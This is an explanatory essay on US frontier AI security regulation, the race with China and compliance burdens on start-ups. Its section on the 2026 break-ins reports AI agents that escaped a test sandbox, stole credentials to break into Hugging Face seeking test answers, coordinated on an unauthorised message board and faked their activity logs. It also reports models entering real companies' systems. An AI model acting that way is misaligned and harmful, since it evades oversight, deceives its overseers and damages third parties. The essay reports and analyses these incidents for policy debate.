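# AI security regulation, competition with foreign adversaries, and barriers to new developers

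## The three aims and how they came into conflict

AI security regulation consists of laws, bills and government agreements meant to make developers of the most capable AI models guard against catastrophic harm. American lawmakers who propose such rules usually also aim to keep US companies ahead of foreign rivals and to leave room for new companies to challenge established ones. These three aims can conflict. A safety review can delay an American model without delaying its Chinese competitors, and a reporting requirement that a large company gives to its legal department may take up a start-up's founders' time for weeks.

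### The Senate framework of April 2024

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island) and Angus King (independent, Maine) tried to serve security and competitiveness in a single proposal. They wanted federal oversight of the most advanced models, and they also wanted the domestic industry to "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries", as Reed's office put it in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The proposal was an outline attached to a letter. Congress never enacted it, but later bills have included most of its mechanisms.

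*Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), available in full in the policy database AGORA, covered only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A model also had to be either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. The senators took the 10^26 threshold from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023, and proposed to review the threshold regularly. The framework addressed only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks.

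Under the senators' proposal, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing capacity would report big purchases to an oversight body and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. A developer would notify the same body before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and meet cybersecurity standards so that nobody could leak or steal the model. The developer would then need an evaluation and a licence before releasing it. Licences would be tiered by risk, so a low-risk model might be released as open source, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or to limited public use. The senators did not settle who should run the system, but listed an interagency committee, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy and a new agency as candidates.

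Vetting buyers and preventing theft keep chips and models from a rival, so these measures serve both security and the American lead. Vetting remains a problem, however. In early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The licence is harder to reconcile with competition against a rival, because developers must wait for an official decision before offering a finished model to customers, and the senators proposed no deadline for that decision. The senators included no provision specifically for new companies, but the high compute threshold protected them because it was meant to cover only models that did not yet exist.

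### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so US laws and bills usually rely on a proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. A leading data-centre chip of 2024 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need about 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 chips running at full speed would need nearly four months. A coverage threshold is any such level of compute, revenue or spending above which a legal duty applies.

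Compliance cost is the money, staff and time that a developer uses to meet a rule. Part of it is usually fixed, so it does not grow with sales. If an annual audit cost $1 million, a company with $10 million in revenue would spend a tenth of its revenue on it, while a company with $10 billion would spend a hundredth of one percent. A rule can therefore become an entry barrier, which is a cost or restriction that burdens new companies more than incumbents, the companies already established in the market. Developers at the frontier also face other entry barriers, such as the cost of hardware. Ten thousand data-centre chips cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

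A rule's burden on developers also depends on what it demands and when. Licensing requires an official's approval before a developer may release a model or a company may operate. An audit leaves that decision to the developer but has an outsider check its conduct. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, includes a lighter and a heavier kind of audit. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains the difference. A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows the safety framework it has adopted. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government, judges whether the developer's safety practices are adequate, which is a much more intrusive task. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, an IVO under the bill as introduced would assess a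 developer continuously and could see unredacted records at any time.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Start-ups can build on it cheaply because someone else has paid for the training. Security officials are concerned that the release cannot be undone and that foreign companies can build on the model as freely as domestic ones. The tiered licence of 2024 would have let a regulator decide whether to allow such releases.

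The rival is nearly always China, even when politicians say only "foreign adversaries", as the four senators did. US export controls on AI chips mainly target China. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, also names China. Lori Trahan's office explained in *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* that the draft would have federal agencies form coalitions with like-minded governments on technical standards, but would exclude China unless the US Trade Representative certifies that it complies with World Trade Organization rules.

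### Security rules and other AI rules

"Security" here covers three dangers: misuse of a model by people who want to do great harm, theft of its weights, and loss of human control over it. The senators of 2024 wrote about the first two. By 2026 lawmakers had added the third, partly in response to incidents. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the act, pointed to an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment the week the bill was introduced.

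The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must be foreseeable and must reach at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute materially to the harm by giving help that is not otherwise public with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The bill addresses theft of model weights in its separate definition of a critical safety incident, which developers would have to report.

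Most AI laws address matters other than security. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but after strong opposition from business it replaced the law in May 2026 with a narrower requirement that companies tell people when they use AI in decisions on matters such as jobs or housing. Other statutes deal with privacy, deepfakes, chatbots and children. Rules like these apply to any company that uses AI for the regulated purpose, including a small employer with hiring software, whereas a security rule with a threshold of 10^26 training operations applies only to the few developers that train models on that scale.

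Many of the cost claims in this debate come from consumer, privacy and bias rules. They are a poor guide to the cost of security rules, which differ in the number of firms covered, the duties imposed and the typical firm's ability to pay. Lawmakers have begun to make the same distinction. The June 2026 draft would have made frontier model development a federal matter while largely leaving deployment and consumer uses to the states, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

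### From the framework to the bills of 2026

The main events, with the 2024 framework falling between the first and the second, ran as follows.

- May 2023: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have made safety tests compulsory for the most powerful models.
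- January 2025: President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, from which the senators had taken their compute line.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, under which frontier developers must publish a transparency report before they release a model and must disclose critical safety incidents to the state, as Brookings explains in *What is California's AI safety law*.
- December 2025: Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
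- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, a state law with safety and reporting duties for large frontier developers that should take effect in January 2027.
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act draft, which combined audits of large developers with a three-year preemption (displacement by federal law) of state rules on model development, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
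- July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill whose duties rise with a developer's size.
- September 2026: Leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in the same month that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety. House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Binding duties come instead from the states, where Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

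However, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills now under consideration: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for the evaluation of advanced models, and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

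MONITOR, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would bring back official approval before release, the central device of 2024. Hashim and colleagues regard this as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The White House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. SAFE, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, goes further in another direction by letting a federal body limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability. This is a form of pacing, which means deliberately running frontier development below its maximum speed, and it conflicts most clearly with the race against China.

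Sponsors still promise all three aims together. When the FRONTIER Act came out in July, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said it would reach only a handful of companies and spare start-ups. Houchin said innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". The June draft had a provision for each aim: audits for security, the exclusion of China from standards coalitions, and a public research resource that would offer data and computing to small companies and other users.

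Democrats competing to shape the next Senate's agenda have similar lists of aims for AI policy. In a letter of November 19, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) called for third-party evaluation of AI models and action on cyber and biological risks. In a single sentence, the letter also proposed promoting competition and open-source innovation and considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance their own capabilities. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is running for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation and stronger export controls, and he has praised the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill aimed at large technology platforms, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Neither senator's list specifies which aim should take priority when a rule serves one at the expense of another.

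That choice depends on how much the rules cost, who pays, and what rivals do in the meantime. If a safety framework, an audit and a reporting line take a trivial share of a developer's budget and cause no delay, they pose little threat to the American lead or to new companies. If they are expensive, lawmakers can spare newcomers by raising the coverage threshold, but the leading companies would still have to pay. The effect on the American lead also depends on China, whose developers might use any delay to catch up or might face binding rules of their own. They might also catch up by copying or stealing American models, in which case tighter security would protect the lead.

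## The case for binding safeguards on the most capable models

Supporters of binding rules argue that making AI safer need not reduce the United States' lead. They believe that developers acting alone will spend too little on safety, that any company that tries to do much better will be at a competitive disadvantage, and that poor security lets rivals obtain American technology.

Their most prominent ally in the industry is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic supported only transparency laws such as SB 53, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". His main example of what had changed was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone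 unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if poorly designed. Under his plan, which Anthropic turned into a draft bill, outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He concedes that regulators often lack the information to judge such trade-offs well, and that a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks.

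### Harm that developers do not pay for

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety will count the customers, reputation and lawsuits it might lose. It has little reason to count harm to strangers unless a court would make it pay, and no court can collect more than the company owns.

Suppose that $100 million of extra testing would remove a 1 percent chance of a cyberattack that does $500 billion in damage. The testing prevents $5 billion of expected harm, fifty times its cost. But if the developer could lose at most $5 billion in such an attack, testing reduces its own expected losses by only $50 million, so it will skip the tests. A legal duty to test would give it a reason to run them.

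In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) derives underinvestment differently. In his model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes misbehaves, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation or incurs a penalty. An agency's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that penalty. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over fees. The agencies add their own training and compete for customers.

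The provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry's profits or the whole market's welfare, because it recovers only part of the gains through fees. If $1 million of training saved the agencies $3 million and the provider could recover only a quarter of that saving, it would lose $250,000. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profits, because lower accident costs help each one take business from its competitors. A legal minimum raises safety investment in the model, although a strict one reduces profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

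This only partly supports the case for frontier rules. Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. In his model, the provider underinvests in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit, whereas the usual argument for security rules concerns victims who are not customers. Including those victims should widen the gap between what a developer spends and what would be best for society, but Tsoy does not calculate by how much. He also assumes that the risk of an accident falls predictably as companies gather more safety training data, which may not hold for rare disasters.

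### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, another company's public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI said the models expected to find the test answers there.

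METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, which differs from OpenAI's first account. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

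Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside testing firm had misconfigured the environment. In the most serious case, as Fortune (2026) reported, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data from a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Anthropic's September assessment, which also covered a fourth incident, concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after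 testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

These incidents fit the externality argument because the victims had no part in the tests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic loss was minimal, but he worries about a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR's investigators documented large-scale cooperation among agents against a target that nobody had told them to attack, but their findings do not establish his forecast.

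### Why one company cannot slow down alone

A developer that takes these risks seriously could spend more time on safety, but its competitors might not. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formalised this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

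A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − d, for a payoff of about s − d. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore does better by cutting corners whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader can't choose more safety than that without being undercut. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40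 percent.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

If a regulator required both teams in the example with total enmity to keep a safety level of at least 0.6, the follower could no longer undercut the leader, who could choose almost 0.9 and still win. But if the rule bound only the leader, the less capable follower would win with a safety level just below 0.3, and the risk of disaster would again be about 70 percent. These results support both a common rule at home and the worry about foreign rivals that ignore it. They also conflict with the aim of leaving room for new companies, since each newcomer at the frontier is another team in the race.

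The model omits much about real competition. It has a single prize, while real companies sell new products every few months. In the model, safety also brings a team no commercial benefit, though Amodei has long argued that it can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which job candidates choose Anthropic for its responsible practices and other companies then copy them. He still regards the opposite pressure as very real, and the record of voluntary promises supports him. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

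People inside these companies describe the pressure in similar terms. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI added that competition by default rewards whoever "is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk".

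The letter is good evidence for the race argument, since many of its signatories help make the decisions in question. It is weaker evidence for any particular law. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were also a minority, making up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google and DeepMind's, according to a count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn and was reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

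The heads of the companies went further on 12 September. In an essay published that morning, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction within nine hours. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but Amodei said that the second step, an agreement among companies, would require coordination across the industry and, because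 of legal obstacles, government support for some measures.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. His challenge is a fair test of sincerity, but a sincere company could still fail it if the race argument is right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's suspicion but does not want the industry to police itself, because he agrees that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely.

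### Security as a source of national advantage

The two-team example suggests that binding only American companies could do more harm than good. Supporters answer that some safeguards, most clearly the protection of model weights, strengthen the country that adopts them. A government that stole a frontier model's weights could run the model without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. Amodei would therefore require developers to test their defences regularly and to work with the government against major attackers.

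Developers already have a commercial reason to guard their models, but they have not always succeeded. In April 2026 a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used the model but did not steal its weights, so the episode shows only a weakness in access control. But a foreign intelligence service would have far more resources than an online forum.

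*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes the much broader claim that giving up safety oversight to win the AI race fails even as a national security strategy. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the strategy makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and he rejects all three.

The first assumption is that a faster country gains a durable lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that gives up oversight for speed would permanently lose that oversight in exchange for an advantage of only a few months.

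Abiri also disputes the claim that regulation slows innovation substantially. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and adds that companies say good governance streamlines their work. He compares AI rules with environmental standards, which he credits with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD.

The third claim is that moving faster makes a country safer on balance, but Abiri thinks it increases the danger at every stage. In the near term, deregulation removes protections against cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation. Later it makes biological weapons available to modestly funded groups, and eventually it encourages countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

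The second reply has the least evidence behind it. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites concluded that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which is reassuring but does not show a benefit. Emissions standards also created a market for electric cars, but it is hard to see what market a safety test for AI models would create.

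Abiri's replies to the first and third assumptions raise a deeper problem when combined. If capabilities spread within months, foreign developers will soon have the dangerous ones too, so American safeguards would only briefly delay their arrival unless other countries adopted similar rules. A short lead might also matter more than Abiri allows, because a few months' advantage could grow if AI speeds up AI research. Amodei takes this possibility seriously enough to limit his own proposal. He says democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, or China's projects will pull ahead.

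### Incidents disclosed without a statute

Opponents of new rules can argue that reputation and self-interest already achieve much of what a law would. No statute was needed for the public to learn about the break-ins. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test and disclosed this five days later. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, and both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate. OpenAI also voluntarily paused some model training after the breach, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) reported that it later paused some internal work on its Astra model, which had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack ability.

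Supporters of binding safeguards reply that this disclosure was late and depended on which companies chose to disclose. Hugging Face had shut down the attack days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the public learned of it only at the end of July. Meta reported a breakout only after OpenAI had, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that voluntary disclosure exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones, which gives every company a reason to keep quiet.

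Existing laws do little to correct this. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, which they define the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual injury or damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED and The Next Web reported that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's law. Arnold and Llerena consider the question unsettled and think the catastrophic-risk condition is the hardest to meet. METR's later finding about the faked logs strengthens the case that deception occurred, but does not settle whether that condition was met. Even when developers must report an incident, they need to provide little more than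 the date and a short summary.

All this makes a strong case for compulsory reporting, and Arnold and Llerena think lawmakers can limit the burden through periodic reports and confidentiality. The case for requiring a licence at release is weaker. The break-in happened during an internal test, and one of the models involved was not yet on the market, so a release licence would not have prevented it. Rules that apply during development come closer to addressing this kind of incident. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. OpenAI opposed that bill and now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

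Stricter security rules for test environments might not be enough either. Researchers expect better controls alone to fail as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The Decoder reported that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the company. For now, METR gets that access by agreement, and its contract with Anthropic lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

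## The case for putting the lead over China first

In the two-team race modelled by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a safety rule that binds only the leader lets a less careful follower win. People who put the American lead over China first think US safeguards could have this effect. They can accept that AI is dangerous, but they argue that the danger grows if China builds the most capable systems first. In their view, a safeguard that made the United States lose its lead would leave Americans less safe.

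### The argument

The case starts from the belief that advanced AI will decide military and economic power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Amodei, who supports safeguards, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that if both countries had AI smarter than almost all humans, China could direct more talent and capital to military uses. Its industrial base might then help it take a commanding lead in everything else. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China has more than twice the manufacturing and defence capacity of the United States, and over 200 times its shipbuilding capacity (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

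The argument also assumes that China is close behind, since a delay would otherwise hardly matter. Chhabra said that Chinese labs keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model to mimic a stronger one. An American safety law mostly binds American developers. Congress can regulate a foreign company that sells in the United States, but it can't regulate how a lab in Hangzhou trains a model for Chinese customers.

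The next premise is that a lost lead is hard to regain. Amodei wrote that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones. He meant an American lead, but the same could happen with a Chinese one. This premise is in tension with the claim that China is close behind. If a follower with fewer chips can get within months of the leader, an American follower should be able to do so too, especially while Chinese labs publish their weights. Both claims can be true only if catching up becomes much harder at some point, perhaps once AI does most AI research.

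The last premise is that slowing down could make AI less safe, the outcome safety advocates want to avoid. If American developers slow down and the world adopts Chinese models, people everywhere will depend on systems that American safety laws do not cover. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, Amodei discussed how models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, would generate information about bioweapons. Any safety advocate would consider that a real concern, though one company's models from early 2025 are weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

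### How officials make the case

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's approach at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his priorities as making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI and protecting workers' prospects. He said that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned other countries against working on AI with "hostile foreign adversaries", according to Stancy (2025), in *'Deregulatory flavor'*.

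Part of Vance's argument for light regulation did not depend on competition with China. VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI* quotes him as saying that a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation stopped innovators from taking risks. However, Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes him denying that all safety concerns "go out the window".

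Trump's executive order of December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), explicitly links regulation to the AI race. Trump claims that leadership in AI promotes national and economic security, that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He argues that state laws impose such regulation, partly because fifty different regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". He concludes that Congress should replace conflicting state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard".

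In the order, Trump does not estimate how much state laws delay developers or cost them, so he asserts the threat to the race without demonstrating it. The only state law he describes is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state has since replaced. He does not mention SB 53, which Newsom had signed that September. He also tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, so his reasoning allows some duties on developers.

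Officials again cited the race with China in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown. The next day Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He suggested that winning would help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should resist an emergency moratorium because "China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). In June, Bessent had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

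Johnson attacked a stronger proposal than Amodei had made. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead.

### Three policies

These officials agree about the danger from China, but their statements support at least three policies.

One option is to have no new rules. Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). He added that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies. However, he had earlier accepted the need for some regulation when speaking to reporters in Ireland, without saying what it should be.

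Bessent would leave safety to the developers but hold them responsible for harm. He refused to give them a "liability shield", blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in, and said the labs "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Liability would make developers take into account some of the harm they might do to others, but only up to the value of their assets, because they couldn't pay more than that.

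Johnson also told reporters that the companies can regulate themselves and should slow down if they want to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his warning about China, because China would gain as much if all the leading American labs slowed down voluntarily as it would if Congress ordered them to. Leaving the choice to the labs makes sense if Bessent and Johnson expect them not to slow down, or if they object to government compulsion more than to lost time.

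Another policy combines light rules at home, which would take little of American developers' time, with strong export controls to slow Chinese developers. Johnson supported the domestic half in the same remarks, saying that AI needs independent auditors and transparency from developers. Anthropic supported roughly this combination in 2025, when it backed transparency laws and pressed for tighter controls on chips.

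A third possibility is for the United States to accept limits only if China accepts the same ones. Johnson came close to proposing this when he said Trump and President Xi Jinping needed to "make commitments to one another", though he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI. Without such an agency, each country would need another way to check that the other was complying. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI risks, wants "mutual slowing" for a different reason. He fears that slowing only the American industry would leave an equally dangerous race with China.

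American diplomacy has so far been more modest. Bessent said in mid-September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). He then proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, but kept chip controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The system was still only an American proposal on 3 October (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). It could help contain an accident, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

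These differences affect which bills before Congress each group could support. Someone who wants no new rules must oppose even a compliance audit. A supporter of light rules could accept the audit but would probably reject a limit on the pace of development. A supporter of reciprocal limits could accept both if China did the same.

### Chip controls and the shared premise

Many people who want safeguards also want the United States to stay ahead. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs the group Humans First, asked in September for guardrails that protect Americans while "making sure China doesn't win the AI race". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* states that democracies must lead in AI and credits export controls with defending their advantage in computing power.

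Amodei has argued for those controls since at least January 2025, when he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for strong ones in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025). A few weeks later, DeepSeek came close to American performance at a lower cost, which made the controls look futile, but Amodei replied that they had become more important.

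His reply depends on companies continuing to spend their full budgets as training becomes cheaper. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. A lab with a budget of $100 million would then spend all of it on a model that would have cost $400 million a year earlier, rather than cut its spending to $25 million. If two labs know the same methods and one has ten times as many chips, both improve, but the tenfold difference in computing power remains.

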